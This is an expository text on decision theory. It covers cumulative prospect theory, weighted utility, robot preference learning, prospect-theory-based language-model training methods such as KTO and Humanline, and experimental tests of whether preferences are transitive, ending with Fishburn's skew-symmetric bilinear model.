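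To estimate the parameters, Tversky and Kahneman had 25 graduate students each attend three one-hour sessions. A computer showed a gamble beside a list of sure amounts, and the student chose between the gamble and each amount. The researchers took the amount at which the student switched as the student's cash value for the gamble. They paid the students a flat fee and did not play out any choices. The median estimates were 0.88 for both exponents, 2.25 for λ, 0.61 for γ and 0.69 for δ.

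The median student valued a 5 per cent chance of winning $100 at $14 and a 95 per cent chance at $78. For the same chances of losing $100, the values were −$8 and −$84. The students therefore tended to seek risk when the gain was unlikely or the loss was likely, and to avoid it when the gain was likely or the loss was unlikely. Of the 25 students, 22 showed all four tendencies. Individual answers were noisy. When students valued the same gambles again on a later day, the correlation between the two sets of values averaged only 0.55.

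Tversky and Kahneman illustrate the formula with a die. The player wins x dollars if the roll x is even and pays x dollars if it is odd. The expected gain is 50 cents. With the median parameters, the $6 prize gets a weight of 0.24 and the $5 loss gets 0.23, both above their probability of one sixth, while each of the other four outcomes gets less than 0.12. The gains contribute 1.64 and the losses −3.08, so the player refuses the gamble. Without loss aversion (λ = 1), the total would be slightly positive and the player would accept.

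Rank-dependent utility with a single weighting function w cannot reproduce the students' weights for both gains and losses. If w gives an even chance of a gain a weight below one half, it must give an even chance of a loss a weight above one half. In the estimates, all 25 students gave both a weight below one half.

Money incentives do not seem to remove the overweighting of small chances. Tversky and Kahneman cite an experiment with students in Beijing, some of whom earned about three times their normal monthly income in one session. These students still priced a 5 per cent chance of a prize at about three times its expected value on average.

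### The common ratio gambles again

The 1992 parameters reproduce the switch in the standard common ratio gambles. The values of the prizes are 3,000^0.88 ≈ 1,148 and 4,000^0.88 ≈ 1,478.

| Gamble | Probability of winning | Decision weight | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: 3,000 | 100% | 1 | 1,148 |
| B: 4,000 | 80% | 0.607 | 898 |
| C: 3,000 | 25% | 0.291 | 334 |
| D: 4,000 | 20% | 0.261 | 386 |

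This person prefers A to B, but D to C. They choose the riskier option (B or D) whenever its weight is more than 1,148/1,478 = 0.78 of the safer option's weight. The ratio of the probabilities is 0.8 in both pairs, but the ratio of the weights is 0.61 in the first pair and 0.90 in the second. Without the weighting function, this person would choose the riskier option both times, because 0.8 is above 0.78. The preference for A therefore comes from the low weight on 80 per cent, and the curvature of v is too slight to produce it.

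The same parameters do not predict the common answers, A and D, to Allais's million-dollar gambles. Those answers require the weighting function to give the step from 99 to 100 per cent more weight than the step from 10 to 11 per cent, and it does (0.088 against 0.009). But with an exponent of 0.88, $5 million is worth about 4.1 times as much as $1 million, so B scores 1.49 against 1 for A, and the model predicts B and D. With these weights, a person who chooses A and D would have to value $5 million at between 1.05 and 1.47 times $1 million. Tversky and Kahneman used prizes of at most $400, so people's value for money may well flatten much more when the prizes are in the millions.

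The reverse Allais effect is a more serious problem, because no change to v can produce it with the 1992 weighting function. Under that function, raising a probability to certainty adds more weight than any other increase of the same size. Anyone who chooses the safer option when both are risky must therefore also choose it when it is certain. Yet McGranaghan and colleagues' 2026 experiment found a strong reverse effect at low winning probabilities. A function with w(0.5) above one half could produce the Allais effect at high winning probabilities and the reverse effect at low ones, but all 25 students in the 1992 study had w(0.5) below one half.

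Tversky and Kahneman did not expect their formula to be accurate in detail. They suspected that the weights also depend on how the experimenter describes the gamble, and on the number, spacing and size of the outcomes. The formula could allow for this, but then the value of an outcome and the weight of its probability would no longer be separate, and the model would predict less.

### Betweenness and weighted utility

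A milder departure from expected utility keeps the indifference curves straight but lets their slopes differ. The betweenness axiom requires that if p ∼ q, then p ∼ αp + (1−α)q for every α between 0 and 1. Someone who finds two lotteries equally good does not mind if a coin decides between them. Independence implies betweenness and also makes the indifference curves parallel.

Weighted utility satisfies betweenness. It attaches a positive weight g(x) to each outcome, whatever its rank:

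V(p) = Σ p(x)g(x)u(x) / Σ p(x)g(x).

Suppose a person gives the outcome "nothing" twice the weight of either prize, so g is 2 for nothing and 1 for 3,000 or 4,000, and their utilities are 0 for nothing, 0.7 for 3,000 and 1 for 4,000. In the common ratio gambles, A scores 0.70 and B scores 0.80/(0.80 + 2 × 0.20) = 0.67. C scores 0.175/1.75 = 0.10 and D scores 0.20/1.80 = 0.11. The person therefore chooses A and D, as the majority did, although their indifference curves are straight and they do not distort probabilities by rank.

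The evidence does not favour this compromise. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, experiments contradict straight indifference curves about as clearly as they contradict parallel ones. The preference for mixtures in McGranaghan and colleagues' 2026 data also violates betweenness.

### Robots that learn from comparisons of risky actions

A robot that crosses a busy corridor cannot be sure what the people around it will do, so each of its actions is a lottery over outcomes. If its designers ask people which of two actions they prefer, the answers reflect both how bad a collision is to them and how they weigh a small chance of one. In *Risk-Aware Preference Learning for Stochastic Outcomes*, Tung, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied what happens when the learning method ignores how people weigh probabilities.

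They describe each outcome o by five features φ(o): the smallest distance to a pedestrian, how far pedestrians had to swerve, progress towards the goal, smoothness of the path and number of collisions. The reward of an outcome is the weighted sum θ·φ(o), and the robot has to learn the weights θ. A person prefers action A to action B with probability

P(A ≻ B) = σ(β[V(A) − V(B)]),

where σ is the logistic function and a larger β means less noise. This is the random-error model with a logistic F, which machine-learning researchers call the Bradley–Terry model. One learner takes V to be the expected reward. The other takes V to be the prospect-theory score and estimates that theory's parameters together with θ.

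The simulated users either chose by expected utility or followed prospect theory with one of two risk profiles. The T&K profile, named after Tversky and Kahneman, uses the median estimates from the students in their 1992 study. The Strong profile exaggerates every tendency by lowering both exponents to 0.80, lowering γ and δ to 0.50, and raising λ to 3.

Both profiles replace the 1992 weighting function with one by the economist Drazen Prelec, w(p) = exp(−(−ln p)^γ). In the T&K profile, this raises the weight of an 80 per cent chance of a gain from 0.61 to 0.67, so even the T&K users differ slightly from the median student.

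Tung and colleagues simulated 50 possible outcomes for each action. If one of the 50 is a collision, and it is the worst outcome, its probability is 2 per cent. If δ is the exponent for losses, the collision's decision weight is about 8 per cent in the T&K profile and 14 per cent in the Strong one.

Tung and colleagues measured each learned model's regret on new scenes. Regret is how much worse the model's chosen action is, by the user's own score, than the action the user would have chosen. When users followed prospect theory, the prospect-theory learner's regret fell steadily as it received more comparisons, while the expected-utility learner's regret stayed higher. The expected-utility learner did best when users followed expected utility, because the prospect-theory learner had to estimate unnecessary parameters.

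More data does not correct the wrong model, as a simplified case shows. Suppose a collision is the only loss, and ignore the curvature of v. A user with the T&K profile treats a 2 per cent chance of a collision as about 8.7 times as bad as its expected harm, because 0.077 × 2.25 / 0.02 ≈ 8.7. For a 50 per cent chance, the factor is only about 2.1. An expected-utility learner can fit the 2 per cent case only by making the collision penalty 8.7 times larger, which overstates the user's dislike of the 50 per cent chance. No single penalty fits both cases, so the learned reward depends on which risks the comparisons included.

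The experiment shows that a learner does worse with a wrong model of its users, but it does not show that people judge robots in this way. The simulated users followed the same family of formulas as the learner that did best with them, and Tung and colleagues leave tests with people to future work. *Noncooperative Human-AI Agent Dynamics* (2026) also builds prospect theory into simulated people, here players in repeated games. The players estimate the payoffs of their strategies with a standard learning rule, then pick the strategy with the highest prospect-theory score instead of the highest expected payoff.

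### Prospect theory in the training of language models

Prospect theory has also been used to train language models. After a model has learned to predict text, developers adjust it using people's judgements of its answers. A common method, Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), uses pairs of answers in which someone preferred one to the other. *KTO* (Ethayarajh, Xu et al., 2024) proposed Kahneman–Tversky Optimization, which needs only a label of "desirable" or "undesirable" for each answer.

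The method compares the model in training, π, with a fixed earlier copy, π_ref. For an answer y to a prompt x, the quantity that takes the place of money is

r(x, y) = log[π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)],

which is positive if training has made the answer more likely. The reference point z₀ measures how far the model's answers to the prompt have drifted from the earlier copy's overall. The value of an answer is then

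- λ_D σ(β(r − z₀)) if it is desirable;
- λ_U σ(β(z₀ − r)) if it is undesirable.

Training adjusts the model to maximize the average value. The logistic curve flattens at both ends, so making an already likely good answer even more likely adds little to that average.

Ethayarajh and colleagues kept the reference point and diminishing sensitivity from the 1992 theory. They replaced the power curve because it made training numerically unstable. They also dropped the weighting function, arguing that people do not see a language model's full distribution of answers. Dropping it removes the part of prospect theory that explains the common ratio effect. If the reference point and the values of r are held fixed, the average is linear in probability, like expected utility.

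Loss aversion did not carry over either. The default settings weight desirable and undesirable answers equally. After correcting for unequal numbers of examples, Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend giving desirable answers 1 to 1.5 times the weight of undesirable ones. When they gave undesirable answers double weight, close to the 2.25 for monetary losses, the score on a set of hard reasoning tasks fell from 52.6 to 30.5. They suggest that weighting undesirable answers more heavily may suit tasks such as preventing toxic text.

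In their experiments, a model trained with the method scored 53.5 per cent on a set of school mathematics problems, against 40.0 for DPO. Removing the reference point lowered the score to 49.5, and replacing the logistic curve with a straight line lowered it to 42.0. *MR-Align* (2025) uses the method's loss function to make reasoning models more factual, and *Offline Safe Policy Optimization From Heterogeneous Feedback* (2025) adapts the idea to continuous control.

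These results show that the curve helps training, but they don't show that it describes how people value text. The right answer to a mathematics problem doesn't depend on anyone's attitude to losses. Ethayarajh and colleagues also offer a non-psychological explanation. Examples have almost no influence on training where the logistic curve is flat, which limits the effect of answers that look badly out of place, many of which may be mislabelled. They concede that the value function for money is "almost certainly different" from the one for text.

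### Putting the weighting function back

*Humanline* (Liu, Muennighoff and Ethayarajh, 2025) restores the missing probability weights to explain why training usually works better online, on answers the current model has just produced, than offline, on a fixed collection that often comes from other models. It proposes that people overestimate how often a model gives extreme answers and underestimate how often it gives typical ones, and that training should sample answers according to these perceived probabilities. Online answers come closer to the perceived distribution than offline answers do.

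Nobody has measured that distribution, and Liu and colleagues consider measuring it intractable because there are so many possible outputs. They assume that the distortion has the same shape as it does for money. From this they derive a rule that randomly ignores some of a text's tokens, the word fragments that a language model produces one at a time. The chance of ignoring a token depends on how far the model's probability for it has moved from the reference copy's. They prove that clipping, which several training methods already use to limit the effect of large changes in probability, is a limiting case of this rule.

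In practice, the method replaces the reference copy every few steps with the model from the previous step. Before computing the loss, it clips each token's probability ratio to between about 0.22 and 4.48.

On instruction-following, online training gave win rates 1.3 to 1.6 times those of ordinary offline training. The recipe closed this gap using the offline data, when that data was good enough. In a mathematics experiment, generating new training answers 64 times less often did not reduce the model's accuracy.

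However, most of the improvement on instruction-following came from updating the reference copy. Liu and colleagues justify that step by saying that people's standards shift as the model changes, which concerns the reference point, not probability weights. Clipping was still necessary to close the gap fully, but the final recipe does not use γ, and its clipping range is the one that worked best in training. In the instruction-following experiments, a reward model scored the training answers and another language model determined the win rates, so no people judged the results. The gains could therefore be real even if people perceive a model's answers quite differently from gambles over money.

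The analogy with money also has a more basic weakness. The 1992 students saw every prize and its probability, and they imagined receiving the money. Someone who labels an answer usually sees one or two texts and no probabilities, and never sees the model's log ratio, which takes the place of the prize. Even real gambles are hard to analyse when they are described without numbers. *Predicting Human Choice Between Textually Described Lotteries* (2025) points out that almost any choice between options described only in words can be consistent with expected utility. The theory more plausibly applies to the robot, whose actions have uncertain results, as long as the people comparing those actions know the risks.

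An experimenter could test whether the weighting function for money also applies to text by offering readers two choices between gambles. In the first, readers would choose between a good answer for certain and an 80 per cent chance of an excellent one. In the second, they would choose between a 25 per cent chance of the good answer and a 20 per cent chance of the excellent one. Any gamble that failed would give a useless answer. If readers reliably preferred the certain answer in the first choice and the 20 per cent chance in the second, that would be evidence for a weighting function for text. The experimenter could then estimate its shape instead of assuming it matches the one for money.

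## Transitivity: do people have cyclic preferences?

Cumulative prospect theory and weighted utility drop independence, but they still give each lottery a score, so neither can describe a person whose preferences form a cycle. Psychologists have looked for such people since the 1950s and recorded many cyclic patterns of choice. They disagree about what the patterns show, because a person with transitive preferences who answers inconsistently can also produce them.

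### Tversky's gambles

The best-known evidence comes from Tversky (1969), in *Intransitivity of Preferences*. He used five gambles, each of which pays a prize or nothing:

| Gamble | Chance of winning | Prize | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 7/24 | $5.00 | $1.46 |
| b | 8/24 | $4.75 | $1.58 |
| c | 9/24 | $4.50 | $1.69 |
| d | 10/24 | $4.25 | $1.77 |
| e | 11/24 | $4.00 | $1.83 |

Each step down the table takes 25 cents off the prize and adds about four percentage points to the chance of winning. Tversky printed the prize as a number but showed the chance only as the black part of a disc. He expected some people to ignore the small difference in black area between neighbouring gambles and choose the larger prize. Between a and e the difference is four times as large, so he expected the same people to notice it and choose the better chance.

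Suppose a person picks the gamble with the larger prize when the probabilities of winning differ by 3/24 or less, and otherwise picks the likelier win. They prefer a to d and d to e, but e to a. This kind of rule can be sensible. An employer who cares mainly about intelligence, but knows that the tests are unreliable, might treat candidates within three IQ points of each other as equal and hire the more experienced one. If experience falls as IQ rises, the employer prefers a candidate with an IQ of 120 to one with 122, and 122 to 124, but 124 to 120.

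Tversky screened 18 Harvard undergraduates and kept the eight who took the larger prize in at least three of the four neighbouring pairs and chose e over a. These eight then chose from each of the ten pairs 20 times over five weekly sessions, with other gambles mixed in so that they would not remember their earlier choices. One student chose a over b 75 per cent of the time, b over c 80 per cent, c over d 95 per cent and d over e every time, yet chose e over a 75 per cent of the time. Majority choices formed cycles for six of the eight students, always in the direction Tversky had predicted.

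The screening cannot have created these cycles, since the weekly sessions collected new answers. But it makes the eight students a poor guide to how common cycles are. As a rough estimate, 13 of another 36 undergraduates met the screening criterion. Only six met it when Tversky doubled the steps in probability, and eight when he reduced the steps in the prize to ten cents. The pattern therefore depends on how the experimenter spaces the gambles.

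### Majorities can cycle without anyone's preferences cycling

Tversky counted one gamble as preferred to another if the student chose it more than half the time. His version of transitivity, weak stochastic transitivity, requires that

if ρ(a, b) ≥ 1/2 and ρ(b, c) ≥ 1/2, then ρ(a, c) ≥ 1/2.

This is the right condition for a person with one fixed ranking whose random errors never make them choose the worse option more than half the time. It is the wrong condition for a group. Suppose three friends are choosing a city to visit:

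- Ana ranks Paris first, then Rome, then Vienna.
- Ben ranks Rome first, then Vienna, then Paris.
- Cara ranks Vienna first, then Paris, then Rome.

A group's majority preferences can cycle even when each member has a transitive ranking. For example, Ana prefers Paris to Rome and Rome to Vienna; Ben prefers Rome to Vienna and Vienna to Paris; and Cara prefers Vienna to Paris and Paris to Rome. Two of the three then prefer Paris to Rome, two prefer Rome to Vienna, and two prefer Vienna to Paris. Pooled answers from many people, including those used to train AI systems, can cycle for this reason alone. One of the earliest reported cycles, from a 1954 experiment on hypothetical marriage partners, appeared only when the researcher added up everybody's choices.

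A single person whose ranking changes from one choice to the next, as in the random-preference model, can behave like the three friends. *Transitivity of Preferences* (Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober, 2011) describes an academic who teaches in a different building on each of three days and always meets her student at whichever of two places is closer. She picks the alumni centre over the library, the library over the coffee shop and the coffee shop over the alumni centre, each two times in three, although her ranking on any given day is transitive.

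To test for cycles in someone whose ranking may change, we need a different condition. A ranking that puts a over b and b over c must also put a over c. It can therefore agree with at most two of the three links in the cycle "a over b, b over c, c over a". Averaging over all the rankings the person might hold gives the triangle inequality:

ρ(a, b) + ρ(b, c) + ρ(c, a) ≤ 2.

The academic's frequencies add up to exactly 2, so they satisfy it. Regenwetter et al. contrast her with a colleague who picks the alumni centre over the library 90 per cent of the time, the library over the coffee shop 90 per cent of the time, and the alumni centre over the coffee shop 70 per cent of the time. His majority choices are transitive, but the sum is 0.9 + 0.9 + 0.3 = 2.1, above the limit of 2. No mixture of rankings could produce those frequencies, because any mixture that matched the first two would have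 him pick the alumni centre over the coffee shop at least 80 per cent of the time.

Song, Jennings and Davis-Stober (2025) note in *Benchmarking the Rationality of AI Decision Making Using the Transitivity Axiom* that, with up to five options, some mixture of rankings fits the choice frequencies whenever every triangle inequality holds. Tversky used five gambles, the most for which this simple test is enough. Song et al. gave his gambles to ten versions of Meta's Llama 2 and 3 language models and found few violations.

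### Reanalyses of Tversky's students

Five of the eight students significantly violated weak stochastic transitivity by Tversky's own statistical test. *Testing for intransitivity of preferences predicted by a lexicographic semi-order* (Birnbaum and Gutierrez, 2007) says this conclusion remained controversial because his analysis did not let each student have a different true order. Five gambles can be ranked in 120 ways, and a fair test compares each student's answers with the ranking that fits them best. Iverson and Falmagne did this in 1985 and found that only one student significantly violated transitivity. But Iverson and others published a Bayesian reanalysis in 2006 and concluded that some of the students were intransitive.

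Regenwetter and colleagues applied the triangle inequalities to Tversky's data and to data from more than 20 other studies, some of them on animals. They concluded that the violation rate, roughly 5 per cent, was about what sampling error would produce, so people's preferences appear to be generally transitive.

Tversky's data are less clear-cut than this suggests. The student described earlier chose a over d 60 per cent of the time, d over e 100 per cent and e over a 75 per cent, for a sum of 2.35. With 20 answers per pair, that is more than two standard errors above the limit. Another student also reached 2.35. But each student's answers give 20 such sums, and some will be high by chance.

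A mixture that fits this student would also need some strange rankings. Suppose utility is a power of the prize and the exponent changes from one choice to the next. An expected-utility maximiser prefers a to b only if the exponent is above 2.6, and prefers e to a only if it is below 2.03. No exponent meets both conditions, so the two frequencies could add up to at most 100 per cent, but they add up to 150. To explain this, the mixture must include rankings such as e, a, b, c, d, with the safest gamble on top and the other four in order of prize. Regenwetter and colleagues allow any ranking, which makes their model easier to fit. One of the eight students gave Tversky a simpler explanation. He said that neighbouring gambles hardly differed, so he took the higher prize, but a and e differed a lot, so he took the higher probability.

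The triangle inequality can also fail for someone whose preferences are transitive. Suppose a person always ranks a over b over c but makes mistakes, 5 per cent of the time on the neighbouring pairs and 25 per cent of the time on a against c. The sum is 0.95 + 0.95 + 0.25 = 2.15, above the limit of 2. Someone who really holds the cycle but errs a third of the time on every pair has a sum of exactly 2 and passes. The inequality therefore tests whether choices fit a mixture of rankings, which doesn't settle whether the person's underlying preferences are transitive.

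### Asking the same question twice

The psychologist Michael Birnbaum solves this by estimating the errors directly. Suppose people answer each question twice, and each person has a true preference that they misreport with probability e. Somebody who changes their answer must have reported correctly once and wrongly once, so a switch in each direction has probability e(1 − e), whatever they prefer. The frequency of switches therefore gives the error rate for that question, which can differ from the rates for other questions.

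Repeating the choices distinguishes cyclic preferences from errors when the error rates are known. Suppose each of three choices has an error rate of 20 per cent. A person who ranks a over b over c gives the cyclic pattern "a over b, b over c, c over a" if they err only on the choice between a and c, which has probability 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.2, or 13 per cent. They give this pattern twice in a row less than 2 per cent of the time, while a person who truly has the cyclic preference does so 26 per cent of the time.

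*Testing transitivity in choice under risk* (Birnbaum and Schmidt, 2010) used this model to test two theories that predict cycles. The gambles included a 50 per cent chance of $100, a 90 per cent chance of $50 and a sure $37. Both theories predict that people will prefer the first to the second, the second to the third and the third to the first. Of 127 students, one repeated this cycle when asked again with the gambles' positions swapped, and nobody did so in a second round of the same questions about 20 minutes later. Another 162 people recruited online gave similar results. Birnbaum and Schmidt concluded that everyone might have transitive preferences. Their results are strong evidence against the two theories, but these gambles lack the small steps that Tversky relied on.

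Perhaps experimenters find few cycles because they give everyone the same gambles, when each person cycles over different ones. Baillon, Bleichrodt and Cillo (2013), in *A Tailor-Made Test of Intransitive Choice*, dealt with this by fitting the gambles to the person. For each of 54 students in Rotterdam they first found amounts of money x₀ to x₅ that were equally spaced in utility for that student. They then offered options like these, whose payoffs depend on which of three equally likely events occurs:

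| Option | Event 1 | Event 2 | Event 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | x₄ | x₄ | x₂ |
| B | x₂ | x₅ | x₃ |
| C | x₃ | x₃ | x₄ |

Suppose gambles A, B and C pay out according to which of three equally likely events happens, and their payoffs are spaced in equal steps of utility. A is two steps better than B in one event and one step worse in each of the other two. B compares with C in the same way, and so does C with A. An expected-utility maximiser is therefore indifferent between all three. Under regret theory, people dread missing a much better result, so a gap of two steps matters more than two gaps of one step, and they prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. Baillon and colleagues used 14 sets of gambles like this, tailored to each participant, but saw few cycles and could not rule out random error as their cause. Like Birnbaum and Schmidt, they tested particular theories of why people cycle, so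 these tests could easily miss someone who cycles for another reason.

### Lotteries that beat one another in a circle

A different recipe for cycles comes from a paradox that the mathematicians Steinhaus and Trybula described in 1959. Take three lotteries, each equally likely to pay any of its three amounts:

- A pays 2, 4 or 9.
- B pays 1, 6 or 8.
- C pays 3, 5 or 7.

If A and B are drawn independently, there are nine equally likely pairs of results. A's 2 and 4 each beat only B's 1, while its 9 beats all three of B's amounts, so A wins with probability 5/9. B beats C with the same probability, because its 6 beats C's 3 and 5 and its 8 beats all three. So does C against A, because its 3 beats A's 2, and its 5 and 7 each beat A's 2 and 4. Somebody who always picks the lottery more likely to pay more will therefore prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, although all three have an expected value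 of 5. Other distributions can raise the smallest of the three winning probabilities, up to a limit of about 62 per cent.

Whether this breaks transitivity depends on what the person gets. *Predictably intransitive preferences* (Butler and Pogrebna, 2018) gives the example of a fund manager who rewards the broker whose portfolio does best. If the broker gets either a bonus or nothing, choosing A against B means choosing a 5/9 chance of a bonus over a 4/9 chance, which any expected-utility maximiser would do. The cycle counts as a violation only if the person keeps the amount drawn and still picks the gamble more likely to pay the higher amount.

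Butler and Pogrebna used the paradox to design 11 sets of three lotteries with amounts in pounds. Most of the sets produced cycles in 4 to 35 per cent of cases. Cycles were more common in a set that offered X (15, 15 or 3), Y (10 for certain) and Z (27, 5 or 5), with each listed amount equally likely. In this set, 59 per cent of people gave cyclic answers in the first round and 60 per cent in the second, and 26 per cent gave the same cycle both times.

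A rate that high is hard to explain as noise. Someone who flips a coin for each pair produces a cycle a quarter of the time. Someone who draws a new ranking at random for each question does so at most a third of the time, whatever the probability of each ranking. Someone with a fixed ranking who errs on each pair no more than half the time produces a cycle at most half the time.

X beats Y two times in three, Y beats Z two times in three, and Z beats X five times in nine, so a person who picks the likelier winner prefers X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X. However, the most common pattern was the reverse, with people preferring Y to X, Z to Y and X to Z. Butler and Pogrebna had expected some tendency in this direction, because a similar cycle could explain why people often put a higher price on a risky bet than on a safer one and then choose the safer one.

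Birnbaum reanalysed these data in 2020 with his own error model and still found significant violations of transitivity, though not of the kind Butler and Pogrebna had proposed. In a later paper he reported that 7 of 22 participants showed cyclic preferences at least some of the time. This is stronger evidence than the original percentages because it comes from a critic using a method that had found almost no cycles elsewhere.

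### Fast choices and slow errors

Response times offer another way to separate preference from error. *Identifying Nontransitive Preferences* (Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Garagnani, 2024) adapts the method from the study of Allais's gambles to cyclic choices. Fast choices are rarely errors, because people slow down and err most when two options seem almost equally good. If cyclic choices came from errors, at least one choice in each cycle should usually be slow.

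They applied this idea to two existing experiments in which people chose repeatedly between lotteries much like Tversky's and could win money. Davis-Stober and colleagues published one in 2015. The other, published by Kalenscher and colleagues in 2010, took place in a brain scanner.

| | Davis-Stober data | Kalenscher data |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 60 | 30 |
| Pairs of lotteries | 20 | 10 |
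| Answers per pair | 48, in four conditions | 20 |
| Potential cycles that violate weak stochastic transitivity | 20.6% | 15.4% |
| Share of those violations with only fast choices | 54% | 90% |

A potential cycle here is any chain of lotteries that returns to its start, where the experimenter asked about each adjacent pair. "Fast" means that the person's average time on a pair was below their own median time.

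A figure of 20 per cent does not mean that a fifth of a person's preferences are out of order, because one unusual preference can create several cycles or none. Somebody who ranks Tversky's gambles by prize, except that they prefer e to a, has cycles in three of the ten possible trios. If they had instead swapped a and b, which are next to each other in the ranking, they would have no cycles.

The stricter test applies the condition used for Allais's gambles, which counts p as preferred to q if, within any given time, people chose p at least as often as q. In the earlier use, the gap between two options was a difference of utilities, which rules out cycles. Here Alós-Ferrer and colleagues let the gap be any function v(p, q) with v(p, q) = −v(q, p). Such a function can represent cycles, so the test can identify preferences for each pair separately and then check whether they are transitive.

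One participant in the scanner chose a 29 per cent chance of $500 over a 32 per cent chance of $475 in 55 per cent of trials, the $475 lottery over a 35 per cent chance of $450 in 80 per cent, and the $450 lottery over the $500 one in 60 per cent. These majorities form a cycle, but the response times did not support the last preference, so the test could not establish that the participant's preferences were cyclic. For another participant, the three majorities were 65, 90 and 60 per cent, and the response times supported all three preferences. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues call such a case a revealed transitivity violation.

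On average, the test identified a preference in 57 per cent of pairs in the Davis-Stober data and 77 per cent in the Kalenscher data. It identified every preference in 21 per cent of potential cycles in the Davis-Stober data, and 19 per cent of those were revealed violations. In the Kalenscher data the figures were 54 and 14 per cent. The rate of revealed violations varied widely between people, from 2 to 40 per cent in the Davis-Stober data and from 0 to 50 per cent in the Kalenscher data. The stricter test confirmed only about 19 per cent of the apparent violations in the Davis-Stober data and 40 per cent in the Kalenscher data. The rest could be noise or real violations.

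### How far to trust the clock

Alós-Ferrer and colleagues call their evidence conclusive because no transitive model, with any form of noise, could explain it. This holds only if, as their method assumes, errors average zero and the speed of a choice reflects the size of the utility gap between the options. A mixture of rankings shows how much the conclusion depends on the assumption about speed.

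Suppose one person draws at random from the three friends' rankings. Paris is one place above Rome in two of them, and Rome is two places above Paris in the third. If larger gaps make for faster choices, the person will choose Rome less often but more quickly. Rome will then lead among the fastest answers, and the test will correctly identify no preference for Paris. But if the person takes equally long whatever the gap, perhaps because they apply a quick rule that varies with their mood, Paris will lead Rome two to one at every speed. The other pairs will behave the same way, so the test will identify a cyclic preference that the person never had.

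Plenty of evidence shows that people decide faster when one option is clearly better, but most of it concerns averages over easy and hard questions. The test works only if the link also holds within a single pair, from one repetition to the next. Participants in the scanner took about 1.5 seconds per choice on average, so they may have used quick rules. Time limits don't seem to affect the rate of revealed violations, though, which in the Davis-Stober data was 19 per cent both with a four-second limit and without one.

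Sampling error is a separate problem. The proof concerns a person's true choice frequencies and response times, but the scanner data contain only 20 answers per pair. In the confirmed cycle above, the narrowest majority was 12 to 8, and a fair coin lands heads at least 12 times in 20 about one time in four. If someone with no preference answered at random, the test, applied to raw counts, would still identify a preference in about 35 per cent of pairs, because one option would stay level or ahead throughout when the answers were counted from fastest to slowest. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues smooth the response times first, which would change this figure somewhat. When the test identified all three preferences in a trio, they would form a cycle a quarter of the time, compared with 14 per cent in the actual data.

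Someone who chose by coin flip would show a revealed violation in about 1 per cent of trios, because the test would seldom identify all three preferences. In the Kalenscher data, revealed violations make up roughly 7 per cent of all potential cycles, so chance probably accounts for some of them but not most.

The form of the cycles also points to something other than chance, because in both the scanner and Davis-Stober experiments people accept a trade-off in small steps but refuse it as one large step. One of the most common cycles in the scanner data is Tversky's, in which people take the larger prize at each of three small steps from $425 up to $500, but then prefer the $425 lottery to the $500 one for its better chance. Of the participants for whom the test identified all four preferences, two thirds had this cycle. The cycle with the highest rate in the Davis-Stober data runs the other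 way. People twice accept a little less money for a slightly better chance, then give up the better chance for the larger prize. This could happen if people ignore small differences in money, but not if they ignore small differences in probability.

Other researchers have fitted models to the same 30 people in the scanner, without using response times. One team found in 2015 that models allowing cycles best described 7 of them. Another found in 2020 that a version of Tversky's theory, in which people compare prizes with prizes and chances with chances, fitted 14 of them well. The lotteries were the kind most likely to produce cycles, so the proportion of people who have cyclic preferences in ordinary choices could be much lower.

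## Comparing pairs instead of scoring options

Cyclic preferences can be represented by assigning a number to each pair of lotteries, though not by scoring each lottery separately. Expected utility supplies such a number, the difference U(p) − U(q), which is positive when the person prefers p. The response-time study of cyclic choices replaced this difference with an arbitrary function v(p, q) that changes sign when p and q are swapped. Such a function can fit any complete preference relation, so it cannot predict choices in untested pairs. In 1982 the decision theorist Peter Fishburn proposed a restriction that still allows cycles but lets a modeller calculate every comparison between lotteries from the comparisons between sure outcomes.

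### Fishburn's function

Fishburn's function φ takes two lotteries, and the person prefers p to q exactly when φ(p, q) > 0. Brandl, Brandt and Hofbauer (2015), in *Welfare Maximization Entices Participation*, write its two defining properties as

φ(p, q) = −φ(q, p),

φ(αp + (1−α)q, r) = αφ(p, r) + (1−α)φ(q, r).

The first property is skew-symmetry, which means that φ(q, p) = −φ(p, q), so every lottery ties with itself. The second property is linearity in the first lottery. Skew-symmetry makes φ linear in the second lottery too, so φ is bilinear. Economists shorten "skew-symmetric bilinear" to SSB.

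Applying linearity to both lotteries gives

φ(p, q) = Σ p(x)q(y)φ(x, y),

where the sum runs over all pairs of outcomes x and y. Call φ(x, y) the margin of x over y. To compare p with q, imagine drawing one outcome from p and, separately, one from q, and take the average margin. A modeller who knows the margins between sure outcomes can therefore compare any two lotteries. Ten outcomes need 45 margins, where expected utility needs ten utilities.

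Expected utility is the special case in which every margin is a difference, φ(x, y) = u(x) − u(y). Since the probabilities in each lottery add up to 1,

φ(p, q) = Σ p(x)u(x) − Σ q(y)u(y) = U(p) − U(q).

Margins can be written as utility differences, φ(x, y) = u(x) − u(y), exactly when φ(x, y) + φ(y, z) = φ(x, z) for all x, y and z. For any fixed outcome w, the function u(x) = φ(x, w) gives such utilities, because u(x) − u(y) = φ(x, w) + φ(w, y) = φ(x, y). An expected-utility maximiser's margins therefore add up to zero around any loop of outcomes, which rules out preference cycles, where every margin is positive.

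Multiplying every margin by the same positive number changes no preference. Adding a constant is not allowed, because it would break skew-symmetry.

### Which axioms Fishburn keeps

Fishburn keeps completeness and continuity but drops transitivity and independence. Completeness holds almost by definition, because φ(p, q) is always positive, negative or zero, and zero counts as indifference. The model therefore represents someone who has no view on two lotteries in the same way as someone who finds them equally good. Continuity holds because φ changes smoothly with the weights in a mixture.

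He replaces the axioms he drops with two weaker conditions. The first, which he calls dominance, is unrelated to the dominated gambles discussed earlier. If lottery p is better than q and at least as good as r, then p must be better than any mixture of q and r. For example, someone who would rather go to Rome than to Vienna or Oslo must also prefer Rome to a coin toss between Vienna and Oslo. The same rule applies with "worse" in place of "better", and a lottery that ties with both q and r must tie with their mixtures.

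The other condition, symmetry, applies when q is exactly as good as an even mixture of p and r. If a mixture with weight α on p and 1−α on r is then exactly as good as an even mixture of p and q, symmetry requires the mixture with weight α on r and 1−α on p to be exactly as good as an even mixture of r and q. Fishburn was unsure whether to treat this as a convention or as a hypothesis that experiments could test.

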